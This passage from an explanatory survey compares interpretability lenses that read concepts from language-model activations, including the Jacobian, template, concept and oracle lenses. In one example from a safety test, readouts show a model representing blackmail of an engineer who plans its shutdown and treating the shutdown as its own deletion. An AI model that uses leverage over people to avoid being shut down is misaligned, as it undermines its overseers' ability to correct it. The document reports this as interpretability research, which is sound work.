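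An experiment that uses no lens also provides some support. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia 6.9B multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. Partway through, they replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a different task, in which the model labels a text "positive" or "negative". When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token, so the readout had correctly located the point at which the model narrows its output to a set of possible answers. However, the letter ranked first in the readout kept changing after that point.

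### Early readouts that ignore the prompt

Gupta and colleagues also argue that early layers make statistical guesses, because a frequent word is the best guess when the model has little information about the context. In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's top token at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time. Only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten, and later layers changed about 80 percent of these early guesses.

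However, the frequent words may come from the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix Aₗ had barely changed from the identity, which leaves a vector as it is. Without the bias term bₗ, the tuned lens gave almost the same readouts as the logit lens. Its whole advantage at these layers therefore came from bₗ, which is the same for every prompt.

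This is unsurprising given the training objective. A lens that can't extract anything useful from a layer does best by outputting something close to the average of the model's final predictions, in which words like "the" and "of" rank high. The output would look the same if the model did start by predicting common words.

To check whether their lens was responsible, Gupta and colleagues trained new versions in which the most frequent token had a thousand times less influence on the updates. That token still dominated the early readouts, which is evidence against a simple training artifact, although removing bₗ would be a more direct test. Gupta and colleagues also studied different models, all open and with at most 8 billion parameters. It is still disputed whether "the" is the model's own early prediction or the lens's default output when it can't decode the vector. In either case, these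 early readouts contain little information about the prompt.

This also affects their finding that, in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. If "the" is at the top by default, it will seem to have been predicted early whenever it is also the final prediction. Their result for answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", is harder to explain this way, because "City" is not a default guess. In three-token answers from Pythia 6.9B, the first token reached the top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Presumably "City" needs less computation once "New York" is in the text.

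Some early readouts depend on the prompt. In *Darkness Visible*, for example, "Lincoln" is the top token after "Abraham" at the first layer. This may just be a memorized word pair, which the direct path from embedding to unembedding can supply.

### A comparison with Patchscopes

One way to check a lens is to compare it with a different kind of readout. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. After each reasoning step, they read the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 0.3. They compared the result with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe its content.

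Across 8,864 steps from three models, Patchscopes and the logit lens agreed on 75.6 percent at middle layers and 74.7 percent at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens missed it. The reverse happened in 0.0 percent of steps at middle layers and 1.5 percent at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure, which rarely reports an answer that isn't there.

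The final-layer figure suggests why the logit lens misses so many answers. At that layer its reading is the model's actual output, so the misses can't come from decoding the vector wrongly. In the middle of an argument the next word is seldom the answer, so a method that reads the next word will miss an answer the model has stored for later. Patchscopes may also sometimes find too many answers, since running the activation through more layers can produce an answer it didn't yet contain.

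Tuned lenses agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 percent of steps in all four combinations of model and task that Li and colleagues tested. This agreement adds little independent support, because both lenses predict the next word using the same unembedding.

### Cost per token, and when a readout is noise

The logit lens requires no training, but computing a full list of scores means multiplying the layer's vector by the entire unembedding matrix. In Llama 3.1 405B, that takes 128,000 × 16,384, or about 2.1 billion, multiplications per layer and position. The model performs roughly 405 billion per token, one for each parameter, so reading one layer adds about half a percent to the computation. Reading all 126 layers adds about two thirds. Following only the margin between "8" and "6" takes a single dot product per layer, which adds almost no computation.

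A tuned lens adds another 16,384² multiplications per layer, or about 34 billion for the whole model, and it needs training before use. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors, though for much smaller models than this one.

An early readout is most likely to be noise where different lenses disagree. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the logit lens and the tuned lens almost never had the same top token, while in the last few layers they almost always did. The layers where the lenses start to agree may be different in other models. Running the lens on a few unrelated prompts also helps, because words that come up each time are a default of the lens or the layer. If the top word repeats the token just read, as happens in BLOOM, it is not a prediction.

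A model can have information that doesn't show up in a readout at a given layer and position. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text in which the phrase "when people say" is first followed by "plasma" and later ends the text. The model correctly continued with "plasma". In the readouts at the last position, the word rose to the top only in the final few layers. But at the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank in the later layers. The model had probably stored it there and copied it to the last position late.

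## Which words an internal state makes the model likely to say

The logit lens and the tuned lens can miss a stored word like "plasma" because both estimate only the next token. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which is also the source of the spider example. If "spider" tops a J-lens readout, the activation points in a direction that, averaged over many texts, raises the score of "spider" at the same position or a later one, though the model may never say the word.

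### The formula

Suppose we change the residual stream slightly at layer l and position t, and let the remaining layers run. The final vector changes at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. If the change is small enough, the response is proportional to it, and a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian describes the response. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which the i-th number of the final vector changes for each unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

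Jₗ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of (∂ final vector at t′ / ∂ hₗ at t)

J-lens(hₗ) = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Multiplying a token's row of U by Jₗ gives that token's J-lens vector, which is its direction at layer l. The token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation, divided by the normalization scale. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the scale is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

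In the same two-dimensional model, the unembedding directions are (1, 1) for "8" and (1, −1) for "6", and the scale is fixed at 1. If the later layers reverse the sign of the second coordinate and leave the first alone, J is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. The activation (0, −2) then gives "6" the higher score under the lens that omits J, but "8" the higher score under the lens that uses it.

| Lens | Vector it decodes | Logit of "8" | Logit of "6" | Top token |
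|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 | "6" |
| J-lens | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | "8" |

The J-lens is correct in this example because the later layers turn (0, −2) into (0, 2). But the layers of a real model aren't linear. A slope describes the effect of a small change, and the J-lens multiplies that slope by the whole activation, so its readout is an extrapolation.

### Fitting the lens

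Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrices as follows.

1. Run the model on a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, from text similar to its training data, and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the d coordinates of the final vector and add up its values at all positions. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of this sum with respect to every stored number. Since information never moves to earlier tokens, the slopes at position t include only effects on t and later positions.
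3. Average the slopes over the positions t. The result is one row of the passage's matrix, for every layer at once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other coordinates.
5. Average the matrices over all passages, which leaves one d × d matrix per layer.

The procedure sums over later positions where the formula averages, as *REVEAL* (2026) makes explicit. This doesn't change the ranking, because with passages of 128 tokens the sum is 64.5 times the average over all pairs of positions, and the final normalization removes any constant factor. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team measured effects on the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

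Fitting the lens takes the most computation. Llama 3.1 405B would need 16,384 backward passes per passage, or about 16 million for a thousand passages. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted a thousand-passage lens for the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B in about three hours on at most three Nvidia B200 processors. Far less text can also be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten passages beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and more data improved it only modestly. Outside researchers fitted a usable lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four passages in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

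The lens needs to be fitted only once per model. Reading a layer then takes one extra matrix multiplication before the unembedding, as with the tuned lens. Checking for a single word takes one dot product with that word's J-lens vector. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, an online tool, offers fitted lenses for a range of open models. When a Qwen model there is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the top word in the readout is "spiders".

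### Why the lens averages over prompts

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with effects of how the concept is used in that prompt. In the spider prompt, a push toward "spider" at the last position should raise the score of "8", because the sentence is about the number of legs. In a recipe or a court report, the same push wouldn't favor "8", but it might still make the word "spider" a little more likely. Averaging over many unrelated texts should therefore shrink the effect on "8" and preserve the effect on "spider".

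Because J is an average over prompts, the lens can be wrong about any one of them. Suppose the corpus has only two prompts, and the later layers multiply the second coordinate by −3 in the first prompt and by 1 in the second. The average is −1, so J is the same as before and the J-lens still gives "8" for the activation (0, −2). But in the second prompt the later layers leave the activation unchanged, and the model outputs "6".

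Wang and Reid saw this cancellation in Qwen3.6-27B. Across 39 layers, the matrices for different prompts differed so much that most of the average cancelled out. When they gave the model a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they could still recover "Italy", which doesn't appear in the prompt. They attribute this to the lens keeping only the few directions that have a consistent effect across prompts.

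Explaining one particular prediction requires a Jacobian computed for that prompt alone. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs one that reproduces the model's output almost exactly. An ordinary Jacobian wouldn't do this, because multiplying a curved function's slope by its input doesn't generally give its output. For example, many models use the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but the slope is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18. Golden's method holds the factor fixed at its current value of 0.88, so the slope becomes 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Treating the other nonlinear steps the same way turns the model's whole computation on the prompt into a set of matrices, one for each input token. The method worked on models from several families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

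These matrices account for the output only on the prompt that produced them, so each new prompt needs its own. They don't show what an activation would do in another context. For the spider prompt, Golden's method would trace "8" back to the input tokens, whereas the J-lens detects "spider" in the intermediate activations.

### Counting, arithmetic and injected words

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model only counted to five. As it counted, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which describe its progress and appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" were also near the top until the last few layers, where the readouts switched to the next number.

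An arithmetic prompt gives a more precise test because the intermediate results are known. Claude Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. At the last position, none of the three numbers ranked high in the first third of the model. They then rose together and separated around layer 71. 21 reached the top first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Experiments that replaced activations found the same order.

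Many of the words the lens lists are probably words that are likely to come up soon, which would be unsurprising because the lens counts effects on later tokens. Some readers of *A global workspace in language models*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, objected that the lens mostly lists such words. One of them noted that in an example about fabricated data, early readouts such as "realistic" and "improved" looked like guesses at upcoming words, and "improved" was in fact the next word. This objection doesn't explain the readouts 21 and 42, because the model was about to write 49.

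The team tested whether J-lens vectors represent words that the model could say but isn't about to say. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They also added the J-lens vector of a word such as "lightning" to the activations over the user's message. In most trials, the model named the added word when it reached the point of reporting the thought. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply. The vector therefore makes the model likely to say the word when the context calls for it, so "disposition" describes what the lens measures better than "prediction" does.

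### The layers where the lens works

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful words from about layer 38 to layer 92. Before that, no words stand out, and the top word changes almost at random from one position to the next. In the middle layers, a few words score far above the rest and often stay on top for several positions. After layer 92, the readouts soon match the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle layers the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that thoughts are conscious when the brain makes them available to many of its processes at once.

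Since all these measurements use the J-lens, the boundary at layer 38 could be a limit of the lens rather than a change in the model. So the team looked for a change at that depth without using the lens. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings, varied the proportions, and measured how close the resulting activation was to each country's own. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's and then jumped to the other's. So something in the model does change at that depth, but the earlier layers could still contain words that the J-lens can't read.

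*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that they do. The R-lens differs from the J-lens only in the backward pass, where it holds some nonlinear factors fixed, much as Golden does, so that fewer errors build up across the layers. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens ranked "Japan" high at the word "sushi" from layer 2, but the J-lens only from layer 14. At "Verona", "Italy" was the R-lens's top word around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000. (These are layer numbers, not percentages.) The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless fragments in the early layers.

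These early words influence the answer. When the researchers removed R-lens directions for intermediate concepts from the first half of the layers, most models lost more accuracy than when they removed the corresponding J-lens directions, though two smaller models did not. The R-lens had no advantage in finding concepts in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. I find this convincing evidence that the early layers aren't empty. It's less clear that they hold anything that takes several steps to work out, because "Japan" and "Italy" are both closely associated with the word just read.

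In practice, one can avoid the earliest and latest layers. *U-Space* (2026), for example, takes its readout two thirds of the way through every model, which is layer 42 in a 64-layer model or layer 27 in a 40-layer model.

### The share of an activation that the words account for

A ranked list tends to contain near-duplicates. "Spider" and "spiders" presumably have similar J-lens vectors, so when one ranks high, the other does too. To get a list of distinct words, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a strength that can't be negative.

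In the two-dimensional example, the J-lens vectors are (1, −1) for "8" and (1, 1) for "6". The best approximation to (0, −2) uses "8" with strength 1 and leaves out "6", because an exact match would need "6" with strength −1 and negative strengths aren't allowed. The remainder, (−1, −1), has half the squared length of the original, so the words account for only half of this activation.

J-lens vectors account for only a small share of a real activation. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, once about 25 of them have been used to describe a typical activation, adding another helps no more than adding a random direction. Together these vectors explain at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. A readout can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the activation. But the small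 share it captures can have a large influence, as the swap of "spider" for "ant" showed.

The paper calls the set of all such sums the J-space. A reader of the accompanying blog post pointed out that the name has misled some people, because the J-space isn't a subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, and the tokens' vectors together can span the whole residual stream. The J-space is smaller than the stream only because each sum may use a limited number of vectors.

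A word can also rank high in the readout without being part of the sum. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) finds a rank correlation of only 0.24 between the two measures. In 90.9 percent of activations, the concept's strength in the sum was exactly zero. Ranking among the top ten therefore does not establish that a word is in the J-space, and most published readouts establish only the ranking.

### The three lenses compared

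Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that does not appear in the text and is not the next token. All the examples below except the arithmetic one come from the R-lens tests, which use similar prompts.

| Prompt set | Example | Concept to find | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
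|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | the color of the planet fourth from the Sun | Mars | modest |
| Association | strangers whispering and holding up their phones | fame | modest |
| Other languages | the opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | substantial |
| Arithmetic | (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 | 21 | substantial |
| Poetry | a first line that ends in "fog" | dog | substantial |
| Misspellings | "resturant" | restaurant | substantial |

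The score depends on how often the concept is among the top k tokens at any layer, combined over many values of k. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest. On the association and poetry sets, the tuned lens detected almost none of the concepts. The next token at the positions tested in those sets is a period or a line break, so a lens can predict it without showing the concept.

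On a prompt with Mars as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the J-lens's top words were "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before layer 58, but after that it also found "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. The team still considers the logit lens very useful because it shows much of the same content in the layers where it works.

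To test whether the model uses these directions, the team removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured how much the output distribution changed. On the multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed it about twice as much as removing either of the others. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also produced the answer implied by the new concept more often. The removal result alone could mean that the J-lens direction overlaps with something generally important, but a general disturbance wouldn't explain the swap result.

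The order is reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was closest to the model's output at every depth, and the J-lens was furthest from it, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature of the method rather than a defect. Wang and Reid's riddle supports this view, since their J-lens recovered "Italy" at a depth where it agreed with the model's top token only 2 percent of the time.

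This defense is sound, but it makes the J-lens harder to refute. If poor next-token predictions don't count against the lens, the evidence for it has to come from hidden concepts and interventions, and the lens's inventors chose the prompts for both.

### Replications on other models

The best independent support comes from experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. Outside researchers who had seen an advance draft fitted a lens with 25 passages and reproduced several of the experiments. Wang and Reid later ran a similar set of experiments on the same model with a thousand passages. Another replication, on four Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of six main findings, most clearly in the largest model.

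The 25-passage lens also showed something that wasn't in the original paper. At the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", the readout contained Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". These tokens appeared on many ambiguous sentences. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases. In a model without them, the standard J-lens would have no vector for the idea, although extensions exist for longer phrases.

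The J-lens did badly in a test on GPT-2. The first part measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only 1 of 23 layers, where the two ranks differed by one. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank for the top token was in the thousands, whereas the logit lens's was never worse than 43. This agrees with the paper by Anthropic's team, which had also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at next-token agreement.

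The second part tests the method's claim more directly. It measured the log-probability that each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead, which a lens built from effects on later tokens should predict well. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's log-probabilities were 8 to 9 lower than the logit lens's at every distance, so it gave those tokens probabilities about 3,000 to 8,000 times smaller. In GPT-2 medium, the gap widened from 5.0 at one position ahead to 7.3 at five. If the J-lens had an advantage on later tokens, the gap should have narrowed with distance.

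This result is evidence against the J-lens in small models, but I would not extend it to large ones. Many of the next five tokens in ordinary text are punctuation marks and words like "of", which a list of concepts need not include. Log-probability also heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The logit lens already works fairly well on GPT-2, so there is less for a correction to fix. The test also didn't look for intermediate concepts or intervene on anything. A better test would use simple two-step questions that GPT-2 can answer.

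Leaving the first 32 positions of each passage out of the fit improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. The first few positions often have unusually long vectors, which can distort an average of slopes. The researchers who fitted the 25-passage Qwen lens skipped the first four for this reason. Even without the first 32 positions, the J-lens lost the comparison at every layer of GPT-2 small.

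### Common words in the readouts

Another reader of the accompanying blog post pointed out that, in models such as GPT-2, every readout is biased toward common words. The learned offset in the final normalization shifts each token's score by an amount that is the same on every prompt. The reader found a correlation of about 0.67 between this amount and the logarithm of the token's frequency.

The GPT-2 test confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.66. Subtracting the offset changed the ranks a lot. At the first layer, the median rank of the right token went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. It didn't change which lens did better, because both use the same offset.

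The same experiment shows how a lens can appear to succeed by predicting common tokens regardless of the prompt. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came top across the 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces.

How far the problem extends to newer models is uncertain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses RMSNorm, the type of normalization in Llama and Qwen, which multiplies by a learned factor but adds no offset, so this particular bonus is absent. Frequent tokens could still have an advantage for other reasons, such as longer unembedding vectors. The reader also argued that the offset inflates the estimates of about 25 active vectors and 10 percent of the variance. That seems mistaken, because the approximation behind those figures uses only the activation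 and the J-lens vectors.

### What the average slope approximates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examine the mathematics of the lens. They treat the average of the present and later final vectors as a function f of the activation h, and ask which straight-line approximation fits f best over all the activations the model produces. The usual answer is the least-squares slope:

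W = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average of the local slopes equals W. This result is called Stein's lemma. For example, the function f(h) = h³ of a single number h has local slope 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1.

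On this account, the J-lens has two sources of error. A straight line can't exactly match a curved function, and the average slope doesn't give the best-fitting line when the activations aren't Gaussian. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink toward the last layer. This would explain why readouts from early layers are poor, and it is consistent with the R-lens improving on the J-lens by changing the backward pass.

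The theorem also makes it puzzling that the two lenses give very different readouts, since the tuned lens learns something close to a least-squares fit to the model's output. One reason is that they have different targets, as the tuned lens is fitted only to the next-token distribution. I think a more important reason is that the later output f depends on activations at other positions as well as on h, and these often vary together with h. A least-squares fit attributes their influence to h, whereas the Jacobian holds them fixed. For example, if the output equals the activation at another position, and that activation always equals h, the least-squares slope is 1 and the Jacobian is 0. This supports Anthropic's description of the J-lens as causal and the tuned lens as correlational.

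Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of the pair's Jacobian. A small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbor. Others involve a few special positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones.

The total also falls with depth, which Yan and colleagues attribute to early layers having more influence. *Gathered, Not Admitted* notes that one can rescale the residual stream by a different factor at each layer, which changes the size of the Jacobians but not what the model computes. The decline may therefore reflect only the scale of the activations. Rescaling does not affect the concentration within a layer, because all pairs in that layer share the same scale.

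If most pairs contribute little, leaving them out might make the lens clearer. Yan and colleagues refitted it using only the strongest pairs, then counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

| Pairs used to fit the lens | Average number of cells with the concept |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
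| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Effects on the same position only | 17.1 |
| Effects on later positions only | 15.0 |

Filtering raises the count on average, but for multi-step facts like the spider prompt, the count fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4 with the strongest 20 percent. The count also doesn't measure false positives, so a lens that showed the concept in too many cells would score higher too.

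The last two rows of the table show that using only effects on the same position finds 91 percent as many cells as the full lens, and using only effects on later positions finds 80 percent as many. In this model, the direction that makes a word more likely now must therefore largely overlap with the one that makes it more likely later.

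## Reading out phrases and sentences instead of single tokens

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can name a concept only if a single token does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from a safety test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. At one position in the transcript, the top entries are "black" and "ext", and the reader has to infer that "black" stands for "blackmail". For a question whose intermediate step is photosynthesis, the closest entry the lens shows is "phot".

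The J-lens formula can't easily be extended to the missing words. It needs the slope of a word's score, but the model scores "black hole" one piece at a time, and scores "hole" only once "black" is in the text. Combining the directions of the pieces doesn't work well either, because, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out, a sum or an average gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction.

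The model itself seems to put split words back together. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that the early and middle layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word at its last token, even when the split is arbitrary, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* also tests this on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 500 words that are single tokens in all five. The researchers fed in each word as two pieces, such as "air" and "port", derived a direction for the word from the resulting activations, and compared it with the J-lens directions of all 500 words. The closest match was the right word at least 98 percent of the time, compared with at most 66.8 percent when they used the first piece's direction or averaged the directions of the two pieces.

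### Chinese tokens that mark an ambiguous sentence

The vocabulary that the model's developers chose partly determines what a lens can show. The researchers who fitted the 25-passage lens for Qwen3.6-27B saw Chinese phrases after the line about the drummer boy. They identified four single-token phrases that behave alike, which they call interpretative meta-tokens. One means "what meaning", two mean "what does it mean", and one means "this sentence".

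These tokens appear in the readout on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short sentences without context, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They tend to appear at punctuation marks. When the researchers added text that made a sentence's genre clear, the tokens became rarer and the name of the genre appeared earlier. Steering the activations away from the four directions made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was given.

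The researchers call these results preliminary. Steering can lower performance simply by disturbing the model, and the tokens might accompany ambiguity without helping to resolve it. The researchers suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have a similar internal state that doesn't correspond to any single token.

### The template lens

To give longer words a direction, Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear and never use it. The team ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. They then computed the word's direction at each layer:

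t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ)

Here μ_word is the average for the word, μ is the average over all the passages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse, called whitening, gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot regardless of the word.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the average activation before "blackmail" exceeds the overall mean by (2, 1). With λ at zero, the direction for "blackmail" is (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1). The second coordinate gets more weight, although it shifted less, because a shift of a given size is more unusual in a coordinate with lower variance. A word's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation.

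If the activations were Gaussian and the word's probability depended only on them, this direction would be proportional to the average gradient of that probability, by Stein's lemma. Neither condition holds exactly.

Gurnee and colleagues tested both lenses on 126 questions whose unspoken intermediate concept is one to four tokens long. The J-lens worked well for single-token concepts but much less well for longer ones, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. The template lens also allows interventions on whole names. When the team asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the lens's direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" didn't produce this change.

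The template lens has the same fault as the tuned lens. Its early readouts sometimes skip the intermediate step and show the answer. This happens because of how the directions are made. Passages that lead up to "Paris" tend to be about France, so the direction for "Paris" can respond to a French topic before the model has computed which city to name.

In the last layer, the template lens predicts the next word less reliably than the J-lens predicts the next token. The model's next word ranked among the top ten only 67 percent of the time when it was in the lens's vocabulary. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and the team removed them from the list.

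### Letting the model complete the fragment

A fixed list of words will always have gaps. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* therefore uses a two-stage method, Concept Lens, that starts from the fragments a token-level lens already finds. For example, one prompt asks for the edge of an object whose gravity lets no light escape. The model should first represent the concept "black hole" and then answer "event horizon". In Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

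1. In the proposal stage, the model receives the prompt again, with a note that a reader will think of a concept beginning with "black", and completes the phrase. The method repeats this with other high-ranking tokens and collects the candidates.
2. In the scoring stage, the model reads each candidate in a fixed text that asks it to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations over that neutral sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the candidate. The method ranks candidates by how well their directions match the original activation.

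The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts per model, each with an unspoken concept of several tokens. The table shows percentages averaged over the five models.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten if the researchers supply the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |

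Most failures happen because the concept is missing from the list of candidates. The template lens's list contained only about a quarter of the concepts, even at 38,400 entries, three times its usual size.

The model sees the prompt during the proposal stage and, given the right first token, completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. It could therefore name "black hole" even if the activation contained nothing about black holes. The scoring stage is meant to guard against this, since a candidate's score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose it. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a matching prompt, the ranking shifted toward the other prompt's concept.

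Swapping two concepts also moved the new answer into the top ten and the old one out in 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model and lens. With template directions, the rate was 1 to 10 percent. This is good evidence that the derived directions affect the answer, although the model may not have used every concept that a prompt implies.

Phrases can show differences that single words would obscure. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one self-contradictory. The readout favored "youngest person" on the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" on the other. Nothing in the reply itself indicated that the model had detected the contradiction.

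### The oracle lens

Concept Lens still depends on a readable first token. The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues tried on Claude Haiku 4.5, proposes phrases directly from an activation. The team first trained a model called the reconstructor to produce the template direction for any phrase from Claude's replies. They then froze it and trained a second model, the oracle, with reinforcement learning. The oracle's reward depends on how closely a weighted sum of its phrases' directions, with no negative weights, matches the activation. On average, the phrases explained 31 percent of the variance in whitened activations.

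A typical readout is ten phrases of four tokens each. In the blackmail test, the readout at the sign-off of an email included "blackmail him by revealing". In a program with a bug, the readout at the indentation before the function's return statement included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake.

At most positions, the phrases look like upcoming text, but at periods, line breaks and similar places, they more often comment on the situation. On the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown, the oracle lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the team let the model continue from that point, it wrote only the expected text, such as "2 hours ago", so the comment did not predict the next few words. The oracle might still have supplied some of the wording itself if it had learned what usually appears in such scenarios.

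Preparing the lens for one layer of a model takes an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The same paper puts the template lens at 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for generating the passages. Calibrating Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B takes 0.1 hours if a J-lens already exists.

### Asking a language model about an activation

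All the methods so far match an activation to a list of words or phrases. A language model can also take the activation as input and write a description of it. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) does this by inserting the activation at a placeholder word in a second prompt, and it requires no training.

The model generates the continuation as it would any other text, so common word associations can override what the activation contains. For example, if an activation represents a banana that the text described as purple, the model may still continue with "yellow".

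*LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training answers come from conversations in which an earlier instruction reveals what the activation should contain. If a user told the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, a later activation should contain something about that plan, and the training data can include a question about it. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on activation oracles, language models trained in this way to answer questions about their own activations. Karvonen and colleagues, who named them, found that they answered better if they were first trained to reconstruct the surrounding text.

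The question itself can affect the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percent. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a theory about memorable brand names. They also note that if a researcher asks whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, an oracle can simply guess that yes is a plausible answer.

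### Natural language autoencoders

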